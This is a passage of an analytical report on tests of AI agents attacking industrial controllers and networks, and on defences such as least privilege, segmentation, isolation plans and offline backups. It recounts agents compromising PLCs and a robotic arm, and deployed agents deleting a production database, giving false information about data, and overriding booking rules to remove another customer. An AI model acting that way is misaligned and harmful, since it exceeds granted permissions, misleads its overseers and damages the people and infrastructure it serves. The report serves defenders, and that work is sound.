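This helps explain how agents can look both skilled and clumsy in the same intrusion. In the JADEPUFFER attack, for example, the agent quickly fixed a failed login but never saved the encryption key. In the Canadian tests, the software that checked the agents' work added to the problem because it sometimes counted a program as working once it had started.

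Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run of each model in each setting, so their results are weak evidence of how often agents fail. The judges were AI models, which may share the agents' blind spots, and no human experts checked the diagnoses. The main models compared, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are older than those that completed AISI's ranges, so planning may have improved since. The network had no active defender, so these failures happened without anyone trying to stop the agent.

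### Booz Allen's laboratory factory

Booz Allen's October 2026 trial covered more stages of an attack on industrial equipment than the other tests, from the edge of a network to moving machinery. In Chantilly, Virginia, the company built an isolated imitation of a factory, with hundreds of devices on its IT and OT networks, real PLCs, SCADA software, a motor and a robotic arm. It divided the network into office, intermediate and production zones, as a real factory might.

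Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that Booz Allen used two models from leading developers but declined to name them. The testers told the models the boundaries of the networks and gave them general guidance, but no source code, engineering documents or advanced advice on industrial systems.

The models achieved all eight objectives. One run went from a break-in at the edge of the network to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, an agent found a robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's safety zones and movement limits, and moved it.

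According to Help Net Security, the model first changed an unused version of the SCADA system's operator display. When it detected that the screens had not changed, it found the version in use and took over the display. It also discovered that one gateway had open, already authorised connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder in that position could send false commands and readings through the gateway.

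Unlike the networks in AISI's ranges, the factory had some defences. Firewalls, separation between zones and security software on the computers slowed the models, raised alerts or blocked particular actions. One PLC at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote start of the motor. The models often worked around these obstacles. They were also harder to detect when they used the devices' ordinary commands and trusted network connections.

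Booz Allen's "eight of eight" cannot be compared with PLCBench's 31.3% success rate because it counts objectives that the models achieved, while PLCBench counts every attempt. An agent that needed five tries for each objective would still score eight of eight. Booz Allen also chose the objectives, sells protection against such attacks, and describes the results as preliminary.

The headline figure understates people's part in the trial. According to Infocom, the models needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or causing any physical effect. This is a sensible precaution near a robotic arm, but it also lets an expert stop a bad decision. The trial therefore shows what a model can do when a person approves the important steps, much as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, and is weaker evidence of what an unsupervised agent can do.

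The models mostly used weak passwords and the devices' own functions, which a skilled engineer could also have used. The result should therefore apply best to factories with similar weaknesses. The models were faster, however, because a single run combined research and troubleshooting that would normally take several specialists days. In a real plant, mechanical safeguards could still limit the physical effects of an attack.

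### Writing new attack code for a controller

In September 2026 the security company Forescout tested a more difficult skill, adapting an attack on a known flaw in one PLC to work on a similar one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the second PLC but could not make it run the attackers' code. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out why and had a working attack after eight hours. It then produced two working versions in 12 minutes.

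The researchers had to steer the model away from several false leads. According to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, the last stage cost more than $500 in model usage fees. An attempt to extend the attack then left the PLC permanently unusable. TechRadar concludes that AI can carry out such an attack, "but it’s not yet worth the trouble".

Whether a ruined PLC counts as a failure depends on the attacker's goal. It would for someone who wants lasting control of a plant, but someone who only wants to stop production might be satisfied. The $500 is a small sum for a criminal group, though researchers who can recognise a false lead cost more.

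### Frenos and its two sets of success rates

The security vendor Frenos tested whether models could plan an attack, but did not have them carry it out. The models received information about the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the goal. They had to arrange the actions into a plan, and the researchers used a simulation to check whether it would reach the goal. Of the 16,980 tests, 13,884 required a single decision, 2,520 required a complete plan and 576 were simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak.

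In October 2026, many headlines gave the best models a success rate of about 90%. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) and the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ both mentioned that figure, but also reported that the three most advanced models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts.

The two figures are for different models in the same study. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that three of the six frontier models succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts, and the other three in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. Frenos also tested four open-weight models. The best non-American one reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%.

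The reason some frontier models did so much worse than others is still unclear. According to Infobae, the researchers considered the three low scorers among the leading models in general ability, so their low scores would be surprising if planning an attack required only general ability. Refusals or differences in safety training could partly explain the gap, but outsiders can't check because Frenos has not named the models.

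Frenos also reported two measures, coverage and consistency, according to Key4biz. Coverage is the share of attack routes that a model solved at least once, and consistency is the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model that tried ten routes five times each and solved each one exactly once would have 100% coverage and 20% consistency. Coverage may be enough for an attacker who can check plans in a simulator, but an attacker with only one chance at a live plant needs consistency.

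Even the 90% overstates what the models could do in a real attack. Some of their plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. In a real intrusion, the agent would also have to collect the information that Frenos supplied, and the Canadian study suggests that agents are weak at noticing when they lack something. In PLCBench, agents that had found and changed the right value on a real PLC still failed to hold the harmful state in 45% of cases.

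### How the tests compare

No test in this table combined real industrial equipment, defenders who respond to an attack, and an agent that works without human approval.

| Test | Starting access | Realism | Active defenders | Human help | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's ranges | Inside the network | Simulated company and industrial networks | None | None during the attack | Completing all 32 or all 7 steps |
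| PLCBench | Network connection to the PLC | Real PLCs, simulated processes | None, though control programs resisted some changes | A description of the process and the goal | Holding a harmful state for 30 seconds |
| CritBench | Files, recorded traffic or a connection to a device | Emulated substation devices | None | Special tools in some runs | A correct answer or a changed device state |
| Canadian failure study | One compromised machine | Simulated company network | None | An expert's plan in some runs | Progress through 9 or 10 subtasks, with diagnosis of failures |
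| Booz Allen's factory trial | Network boundaries supplied | Real controllers and machinery in a laboratory | Firewalls and security software, with no reported team fighting back | Approval before each exploit or physical action | Achieving each of 8 objectives |
| Forescout's controller test | A PLC in the laboratory and a known attack on a similar one | Real PLC | None | Researchers corrected false leads | Running the attackers' code on the PLC |
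| Frenos's planning study | Assumed access, described to the model | Written plans checked in a simulation | None reported | Information about the target and possible actions | A plan that reached its goal in the simulation |

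## Access control, network separation and monitoring

These tests give little direct evidence of how well any particular defence works against an AI agent. But an agent has to take the same steps as a human intruder, and a defender can interrupt any of them. The controls that work against human intruders mostly work against agents too, though an agent may leave defenders less time to react.

### Logins and permissions

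Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key, so an intruder can't get in with a stolen or guessed password alone. The gateway at the Monterrey water utility required only a password. The attacker's guesses were wrong, but a correct one would have opened the gateway. A second factor would have blocked the attacker even then.

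Unit 42 reviewed more than 750 incidents from 2025 and found identity weaknesses in 90% of them, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. The category is broad, and Unit 42's parent company sells security products, but the finding fits the cases described earlier, in which attackers mostly logged in with credentials they had found.

Multi-factor login protects people's accounts better than programs' accounts, because a program running unattended has nobody to confirm the login. AI agents often target programs' credentials. Alger (2026) describes an intrusion in which, according to Sysdig, an AI agent carried out the steps after the break-in. The agent took cloud credentials from the first machine, used them to find a login key in the victim's store of secrets, and used the key to reach a database and copy its contents, all in under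 an hour. In another case, Unit 42 found that agents had searched the victim's source code for secrets and then got into the system that held its administrators' credentials.

Least privilege limits what an intruder gains from each of these finds. In Sysdig's case, the credentials on the first machine could read the store of secrets. If that machine didn't need to read secrets, the owner could have removed the permission without disrupting anything, and the agent would not have obtained the key. An organisation with thousands of accounts will get some permissions wrong, but an intruder needs a mistake at every step to reach the database.

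Separate administrator accounts apply the same idea to people. An administrator needs wide permissions to repair a server but not to read email. With two accounts, malware that arrives by email gets only the ordinary account's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the national signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, also advises administrators to manage network equipment only from dedicated computers, so that they never enter the administrator password on a computer used for email.

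Requiring a second person's approval interrupts the last step, the destructive command. The database or cloud service holds a request to delete a table until somebody else confirms it from a separate account, so an intruder with only one administrator's password can't delete anything. At PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, such a rule would have held the command for somebody to review.

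The person approving a deletion should see what the system is about to delete, not only the requester's explanation, because the agents in the Replit and JADEPUFFER cases both gave false information about the victims' data. Approval suits commands that are rare and hard to reverse, since somebody who confirms 200 harmless requests a day will probably confirm the next one without reading it.

### Credentials for an organisation's own agents

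An organisation's own AI agents need accounts too, and many of the accidents described earlier happened because the agent's account had far more permissions than its task required. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and keys. If ten agents share one key, investigators can't tell from the logs which one deleted a record, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

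The agencies also recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and setting expiry times when one agent passes permissions to another. Suppose a water utility's agent calculates the monthly bills. It needs to read meter data and add new bills, but not to change old bills or delete anything. For each job, the utility could issue a new credential that grants only the two permissions the agent needs and expires after 15 minutes. An intruder who found the credential in a log file a week later could not use it.

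Short credential lifetimes mainly protect against credentials that leak and are found later. They do little to prevent misuse before expiry. PocketOS's agent took nine seconds to carry out its deletion, and a 15-minute credential lasts 100 times as long. Narrow permissions would have prevented the deletion.

People with few permissions can also misuse an agent that has broad ones. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem. The usual remedy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request as well as the agent's own. The agencies add that systems should check permissions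 at every request, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date an hour later.

They also want organisations to prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs that record their actions. A person should approve the deletion of critical records. The system's designers should decide which actions need approval, because an agent given that choice can decide that its own action needs none.

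A minor incident in Australia shows what the agencies mean. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant reserved gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system's rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Instructing the agent to behave better might have helped, but a booking system that blocked customers from changing each other's places would have been more reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review what they do.

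The five countries' agencies all advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Taken literally, this rules out giving an agent any write access to a production database or a controller. Some companies evidently don't follow this advice. It rests on expert judgement and invented scenarios, since nobody has published a trial comparing accident rates with and without these controls.

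### Separating the networks

Network segmentation interrupts lateral movement. Firewalls between zones allow only listed connections, so a plant's data server may send readings to the office, but an office laptop can't open a connection to a PLC. To reach the PLC, an intruder on the laptop must first take over a machine that the firewall allows to connect to it.

The list of connections a firewall allows matters as much as the firewall itself. In Booz Allen's laboratory factory, one gateway already had authorised connections to 14 industrial devices, so an intruder who controlled it could have reached them without getting past another barrier. Allowing those connections in effect put the gateway and all 14 devices in the same network zone.

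Software settings on network equipment can keep two networks apart while both use the same switches and cables. The Australian Signals Directorate considers this minimally effective and accepts it only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who takes over the equipment can change the settings. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, so an intruder cannot connect them this way.

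A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, physically limits traffic between the plant and office networks to one direction. Typically, a transmitter on the plant side sends light down a fibre to a receiver on the office side, which has no transmitter to send anything back. Managers still get their production figures, but an intruder in the office network can't send commands back through the fibre, however capable their AI agent is.

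The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommends one-way gateways, where appropriate, for sending stored plant data to the office. But many programs expect an acknowledgement of each message, and the ASD warns that a badly installed data diode, the device that enforces one-way flow, can disrupt operations by dropping these replies. A diode also blocks remote repairs, and a plant that keeps a second, two-way connection for its engineers still has to defend that connection by other means.

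Owners can only guard the connections they know about, so the ASD tells operators to record every link to a vital system, including links to contractors, other utilities and mobile or satellite networks, before they build barriers. The attackers who shut down the Polish turbine, for example, came in from a wind farm, not through the plant's office.

### Limits on writing to a controller

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA asks operators to plan for a worst case in which attackers already have a foothold in the OT network. In that case, the remaining defence is to restrict who can change a controller and what changes it will accept.

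The August advisory deals mostly with the first of these. The agencies want owners to begin by listing their controllers and comparing the built-in software on each with a known good copy. The listing can be difficult because a contractor may have connected a controller to the internet for remote maintenance without the owner realising. No controller should be reachable from the internet, and all remote access to OT should require multi-factor login. Inside the plant, only approved engineering workstations should be able to connect to controllers with programming software, and owners should switch on the controllers' own passwords and write protection. A script on any other machine should then fail, even if its author knows which value to change.

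The agencies also recommend alerts for write commands outside maintenance periods and for configuration changes that match no work order. These alerts are useful because plants keep regular schedules. If engineers reprogram a controller on four planned days a year, a new program on any other day is worth checking with them. The alerts will catch malicious writes more reliably than malicious reads, because ordinary monitoring software, which the attackers' scripts imitated, reads from controllers all day.

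Drawing on PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues also recommend restricting engineering access to approved machines, and they suggest checking each write against the state of the process. The invented water tower's level is normally about 4 metres, and it overflows at 6, so a check could accept a new target between 3 and 5 metres and reject 7. It could also reject a command to start the pump when the tower is nearly full, although the same command is harmless when the tower is low. A permission check can't make this distinction because it tests only who sent the command. The process-state check has to run somewhere the intruder can't rewrite it, and engineers need a way to override it during tests and repairs.

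Safety functions need separate equipment for the same reason. In PLCBench, the protective logic was part of the control program, and it had gaps. In the single-tank process, the harmful state began slightly below the level at which the protection acted. In the process that combined level and temperature, the protection responded to a high level by adjusting the water flow but not the heater, so the tank could stay both too full and too hot. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise owners to protect against dangerous combinations of values as well as single extreme ones. Where the consequences justify it, they also recommend a safety mechanism that does not depend on values an intruder can change through the controller.

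Their last recommendation is to avoid granting write permission along with detailed monitoring data, which had helped the agents complete their attacks. A maintenance company that analyses pump vibrations needs the readings but doesn't need to set the pump's speed. If its account allows both, an intruder who steals it can control the pump and use the readings to learn how.

Zhou and colleagues did not test any of these measures. PLCBench shows where agents got through, so it is reasonable to put barriers at those points, but a later experiment would have to measure how many agents the barriers stop.

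### The timing condition

Most of these barriers delay an attacker and do not stop the attack for good, so somebody has to notice the attack in the meantime. Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, put this as a formula in the 1990s:

P > D + R

P is how long the protection holds, D is how long it takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to respond and stop it. In Schwartau's example, a jewellery shop's window breaks at once, so P is zero, while detection and the arrival of the police together take 121 seconds. The alarm works and the police are quick, but the robbers get away because the shop needed glass that could hold them up for more than two minutes.

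Suppose an attack on a plant takes 16 minutes, about as long as the run in Booz Allen's laboratory factory, and the staff need 30 minutes after an alarm to work out what is happening and disconnect the intruder. Even if the alarm goes off in the first second, they are 14 minutes too late. The plant has to respond faster or make the attack take longer, because better detection can't make up those 14 minutes.

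| Defence | Detection | Response | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff respond, immediate alarm | 0 min | 30 min | 30 min | 14 minutes too late |
| Staff respond, alarm after 5 minutes | 5 min | 30 min | 35 min | 19 minutes too late |
| Automatic isolation, alarm after 5 minutes | 5 min | 1 min | 6 min | 10 minutes to spare |
| Automatic isolation, alarm after 20 minutes | 20 min | 1 min | 21 min | 5 minutes too late |
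| Staff respond, alarm after 5 minutes, extra barriers stretch the attack to 40 minutes | 5 min | 30 min | 35 min | 5 minutes to spare |

With automatic isolation, software cuts the connection as soon as the alarm goes off. In this example, it gives the plant up to 15 minutes to detect the attack, instead of none. Isolation does not help if the intrusion goes unnoticed, as it did for over a week at the Polish heating plant.

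The attacker's time should be measured until the harm occurs, which may be well after the intruder reaches a controller. If the intruder raises the target level of the water tower, the tower still takes four hours to overflow, so staff who respond after 35 minutes have plenty of time to prevent it. Deleting a database or tripping a turbine takes seconds, so the organisation has to stop the attack before the final command or prevent the command from working.

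Measured attack times vary widely. Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's annual threat report, which found that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Those times cover only the first lateral movement, and reaching a critical system may take many more steps. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes a Unit 42 case in which a person directed agents through a company's network in that time. OpenAI's models took longer at Hugging Face in July 2026. Akamai, which sells network security, describes that intrusion as lasting two and a half days, with 17,600 recorded actions and nobody directing it. People can respond to an attack of that length if something alerts them.

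The 30-minute response may be optimistic for many organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*, Mike McPherson of the security company ReliaQuest said that defenders contain an attack in four minutes on average with AI agents and in 16 hours without automation. ReliaQuest sells the automation, and its manual figure probably includes nights and weekends when nobody was monitoring. But even if manual containment took a tenth of that time, it would be far too slow for a 16-minute attack.

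### What a false alarm costs

If security software automatically isolates equipment in a running plant, a false alarm can interrupt production, whereas on an office network it may lock somebody out of a laptop for an hour. The plant's owner therefore has to consider how often the software will raise false alarms.

A plant's monitoring software might check 20,000 connections a day and wrongly flag one in 100,000 (all figures here are invented). Even this excellent error rate produces 73 false alarms a year. If each one isolates the plant and stops output for two hours, at £10,000 an hour, the false alarms cost £1.46 million a year. If the plant has a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost £5 million, isolation could prevent an average loss of £250,000 a year. This is far less than the false alarms cost, so the owner would justifiably switch the software off.

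The answer changes if the first alarm triggers a cheaper response. Suppose the software only ends remote sessions and blocks engineering connections while the controllers keep running their programs, and each false alarm wastes £200 of an engineer's time. The year's false alarms then cost £14,600. Full isolation can wait for stronger evidence or a person's decision. Preventing an attack that could kill people would justify many more false alarms than preventing one that spoils a batch of yoghurt, but a sudden disconnection can itself be hazardous if operators lose readings they need.

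The ASD's guide to isolating vital systems, published jointly with CISA (2026) in July, takes this graduated approach. In its example, an imaginary electricity transmission company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own offices. It next cuts every link between OT and other networks, then the less important links between its OT and that of other companies, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The company sets the conditions for each step in advance so that nobody has to argue about them during an attack.

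Isolation works only if the plant can run without the systems it is cut off from. If a server in the office network checks operators' passwords, cutting the link may lock them out of their own screens. Backups, clocks and maintenance documents can also depend on the office network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets operators the goal of being able to run vital systems in isolation for three months while still providing critical services. The agency advises them to test the isolation of all their vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal that it depends on another, and to keep a paper copy of the isolation plan.

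Isolating systems for three months is demanding and creates its own risks. Isolated systems miss security updates, and outside specialists can't see what is happening on them. Staff have to bring data in on portable drives, which can carry malware. Complete isolation may be impossible for a company that serves its customers over the internet or has equipment scattered across a country. The ASD tells such operators to strengthen the boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly.

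### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a summer 2025 experiment with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Researchers there gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools for acting on a network and had it reproduce attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. When one tool failed, Claude found another way to continue.

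PNNL estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The saving matters mostly because defenders want to repeat an attack after each repair to see whether it still works. Testing five repairs would take 15 hours at the faster rate and several months at the slower one. The estimate is not based on a timed comparison, and Anthropic, which sells the model, does not report that the work improved the plant's defences. The work does show that defenders had such help more than a year ago, from a model that is now old.

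AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes more of the practical difficulties. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for faults in a test copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

The models found serious faults that AISI had not known about, and its engineers fixed them. One fault let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data through a chain of five steps. The engineers could follow the chain once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found this fault for less than £150 in usage fees, and the fees for the whole project were less than £1,000.

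Engineers' time cost more than the fees. The easiest method to set up, in which a model only read the platform's source code, produced the most reports of severe faults and also the most false alarms. Some of the reported faults were deliberate design choices, and others were harmless because of protection elsewhere in the code. Only experienced engineers could tell the difference, so this method took the most human time. Methods in which the model had to carry out the attack gave clearer results, since an attack either works or doesn't. A small water utility could afford the £1,000 but may not have an engineer who can sort the reports.

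The exercise also happened to test detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing that the autonomous agent did, so D in Schwartau's formula was unlimited and even an instant response would not have helped. A more advanced system flagged repeated attempts to use other identities and unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't say how quickly, but at least some of an agent's behaviour is conspicuous enough for good monitoring to detect.

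Booz Allen claims a much larger benefit for defenders, the cut of more than 95% in autonomous attackers' success mentioned earlier. The countermeasures in its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) include deception, which means placing false information where an intruder will find it. For instance, a fake administrator password has no legitimate use, so any attempt to log in with it is a reliable alarm, and the agent wastes time trying it. Agents in the Canadian tests often kept trying a password that didn't work, so deception could plausibly be effective against them.

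The 95% reduction, however, is a vendor's claim that nobody else has reproduced, and Booz Allen supports it with a single sentence. The company doesn't give the number of attempts, the models involved or the success rate without countermeasures. Without that rate, a defender can't tell how often attacks still succeed, because a fall from 80% to 4% and a fall from 20% to 1% are both reductions of 95%.

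Booz Allen also wants trusted AI agents to take limited defensive actions themselves, such as repairing exposed flaws at the edge of a network. This would shorten response times, but an agent that can repair and disconnect systems has powerful permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encourages organisations to explore AI for security while warning that combining autonomy with such permissions can lead to unintended actions and to failures that spread between connected systems. In Booz Allen's own survey of US federal technology leaders, only 28% were confident that their organisations could deploy agents securely.

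### Limits set by AI developers

Model developers can interrupt some attacks earlier, when the attacker asks a model for help. A developer that offers its model only as a service can train it to refuse harmful requests, use automatic filters to detect signs of an attack, close the accounts of people it catches, and withdraw the model completely. Anthropic, for example, banned 832 accounts in a year, though the effect of these controls is hard to measure.

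Refusals also hinder defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. A utility checking its firewall for flaws needs roughly the same information as an intruder. Vetted access is meant to address this. The developer checks who a customer is and what the work is for, and opens the strongest cyber abilities only to those it approves. Booz Allen argues for giving defenders and researchers this kind of access, with secure environments and logs of what they do. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and organisations that don't may have to defend themselves with weaker models. Lagarde has a similar worry about European banks.

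All of these limits depend on the developer's control of the model. A developer who releases an open-weight model gives up that control and can't take the model back. Refusals are part of the model itself, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does not treat them as lasting protection in a model that others can modify. Open-weight models also help defenders, because a plant can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, and no supplier can cut off its access.

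How much this weakens the limits depends on how good the open-weight models are. In July 2026, AISI placed the best ones 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers this evidence weaker because it has few such networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated company network.

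Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but cheaper model can therefore afford many more attempts, although repetition won't help if the model can't complete one of the steps at all.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026. If open-weight models followed 4 to 7 months later, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict this. Booz Allen's ranking suggests that the gap to the best model may be wider. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored 37 and 38, against 80 for Claude Mythos, though these scores are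 for models without attack software.

Within four months, an operator can take its controllers off the internet, add multi-factor login and agree on the conditions for isolating the plant. Controllers that lack passwords or write protection take much longer to replace, and many will probably still be in use when open-weight models match the best closed models of 2026.

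## Offline backups and recovery

Some intruders will get past access controls, and the victim then needs an intact copy of its data. Japan's National Police Agency, in its report on cyber threats in 2025, describes ransomware attackers who search a network for important data and backups before they encrypt anything. They often encrypt the backups too, to obstruct recovery.

### Which copies an intruder can destroy

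Organisations copy their data in several ways. After an attack, the main difference between the copies is whether someone with stolen administrator rights could have destroyed them.

| Copy | What it is | Could an intruder with administrator rights destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | A second live database that receives every change | Yes, because it repeats a deletion almost at once |
| Ordinary backup | A copy from an earlier time, on storage connected to the network | Yes, if the stolen account can also manage the backups |
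| Immutable backup | A copy that the storage system refuses to change or delete for a set period | Not during that period, as long as no administrator can shorten it |
| Offline backup | A copy on a tape or disk that staff disconnect between backup sessions | Not while it is disconnected |

A cloud folder that copies files automatically may replicate changes to them rather than keep a separate backup. TechRadar's *Backups won’t save you from this version of ransomware* mentions a CISA warning that encrypted files can synchronise to the cloud and overwrite the clean versions.

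An offline backup is exposed while it is connected. If staff plug in the same disk every night, an intruder who is active at that hour can encrypt it. If they rotate three disks, the intruder can reach only the one that is connected. Somebody has to swap the disks and fetch them when they are needed, so most organisations also keep online backups for everyday mistakes.

An attacker can also make backups hard to restore without touching the data in them. In *Organisations delusional about ransomware recovery capability* (Tredger, 2026), Hendrik de Bruin of the security company Check Point says that some attackers corrupt the backup catalogue. The catalogue records which files are in which copy, and without it, staff may have to read through hundreds of tapes to find one database. Restoring encrypted backups also requires the encryption key, so the catalogue and the key should each have their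 own offline copies.

### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the latest moment to which an organisation can restore its data. The organisation loses everything entered after that. If a company backs up its database at 02:00 each night and an attacker wipes the database at 17:00, the company loses 15 hours of entries unless its transaction logs survive. If it sends the logs to protected storage every ten minutes, it loses at most ten minutes of entries.

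The recovery time is how long the organisation takes to get the system working again. Restoring a 40-terabyte database takes about 11 hours at one gigabyte a second, and more than four and a half days at a tenth of that speed. Neither figure includes checking the data. If checking takes as long as copying, and the first backup turns out to contain false records, staff need about 44 hours at the faster speed to restore and check two copies.

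Recovery point and recovery time call for different spending. More frequent copies improve the recovery point but do not shorten the recovery time, which depends on storage speed, spare servers and practice.

### How long to keep backups

An intruder who alters records unnoticed for longer than a company keeps its backups can leave it with no clean copy. If the changes began 20 days ago and the company keeps each backup for 14 days, the oldest copy dates from six days after the first change.

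Retention, the length of time for which the company keeps each backup, therefore has to exceed the delay before detection. It also needs some margin:

R ≥ D + I + H

A company needs to keep its backups for at least the sum of three periods: the delay between the first false entry and its discovery, the interval between backups, and the time that passes before somebody stops the old copies from expiring. The interval counts because, with daily backups, the last clean copy may be up to a day older than the first false entry. That copy then has to survive while staff work out what has happened. If discovery takes 20 days, backups are daily, and staff take another three days to stop the old copies from expiring, the company needs to keep backups for at least 24 days. The lock on an immutable backup has to last as long, or an undetected intruder can wait for it to expire.

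An organisation can't know in advance how long tampering will go unnoticed, but it can limit the delay. If a utility compares its billing records with the bank's every month, it should find a false payment within about a month. If it compares them once a year, it needs more than a year of backups. Keeping backups longer can partly make up for checking less often.

A company can keep backups going back a year without storing a copy for every day. It could keep daily copies for two weeks, weekly copies for three months and monthly copies for a year, or about 39 copies instead of 365. But because the older copies are a month apart, if false entries began eight months ago, the last clean copy may be up to a month older than the first of them.

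### Finding a clean copy and replaying what followed

Restoring the newest backup loses the least data, but it may be unsafe. The security vendor Elastio points out in *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan* that backups keep running between the break-in and its discovery. A backup from that period can be complete and undamaged and still contain the attacker's software or altered records.

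According to Rubrik (2025), a company that sells backup systems, staff first find out which systems the attacker touched and when the breach began, then mount the candidate backups one at a time and scan them. Dating the breach depends heavily on logs. The National Police Agency advises victims to disconnect infected machines from the network but not to switch them off in a hurry, because doing so can destroy the logs. The Tochigi Prefectural Police in Japan warn that attackers erase both logs and backups, so an organisation needs protected copies of both.

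Once staff have found one false record, they can use the backups to date the change. With 30 daily copies, they first check that record in the middle copy. If it is already false there, the change happened earlier, and if it is correct, the change happened later. Each check halves the range, so five checks are enough. This only dates the change to that record, and the intruder may have changed others earlier.

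Staff need separate checks to find malware and false payments. They can deal with the malware by reinstalling the database software from its original source and restoring only the data from the backup. They should also close the attacker's way in and replace the stolen passwords before reconnecting anything.

The bank then uses its logs to replay the transactions made after the clean copy, leaving out the intruder's changes. Sometimes a genuine transaction depended on a false one. Suppose a customer has £500 in the clean copy, an intruder adds a false credit of £400, and the customer withdraws £700 the next day. Without the false credit, the replay leaves the account at minus £200. The bank can't leave out the withdrawal, because it really happened, so somebody has to decide how to treat the debt. The bank then reconciles the rebuilt accounts with outside records, which may reveal false entries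 that the investigators missed.

### Protected copies of bank records

Bank Sepah's engineers reportedly found the same damage at the recovery site as at the main data centre. To prepare for this kind of situation, American financial firms created Sheltered Harbor in 2015, a shared standard for storing protected copies of customers' accounts. Veritas, which sells backup software, describes it as a plan for when every other way of restoring critical systems has failed, including the bank's own backups.

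Each night, a participating bank copies its critical account data in a standard format to a vault. According to Veritas' *Sheltered Harbor*, the vault is encrypted, unchangeable and completely separate from the bank's infrastructure, and the bank can run its own or use its service provider's. With one product, described in Dell Technologies' *PowerProtect Cyber Recovery for Sheltered Harbor*, the bank extracts the data on its production systems and sends it over an automated, isolated connection to the vault, which then locks the copy for a set period.

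The copy contains much less than a full backup. It holds customer accounts, balances and enough transaction history for the next day's business, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The bank also chooses in advance a restoration platform that can load this data and give customers access to their money while the bank repairs its own systems, according to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*. A common format should let the platform read the bank's records even if it has never run the bank's software.

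Independent auditors check each participant's safeguards every year, according to the community bankers' association ICBA. The scheme is open to banks, brokers and service providers of all sizes.

Sheltered Harbor protects best against deletion and encryption. If an intruder alters a balance before the nightly copy is made, the vault will preserve the false balance. The vault also lacks payments made since the last copy, so the bank still has to reconstruct up to a day's business with help from payment systems and other banks.

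The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) legally requires comparable protection but does not prescribe a common vault or format. Article 12, as reproduced on the website Springlex, requires financial firms to test their backups and restoration procedures periodically. Firms that restore data on their own systems must use systems "physically and logically segregated" from the source. One firm asked whether "source" meant the live system or the place where the backup is stored. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, answered in *DORA038* that the term has no definition. The cautious reading is to separate the restored system from both, since an intruder might have reached either.

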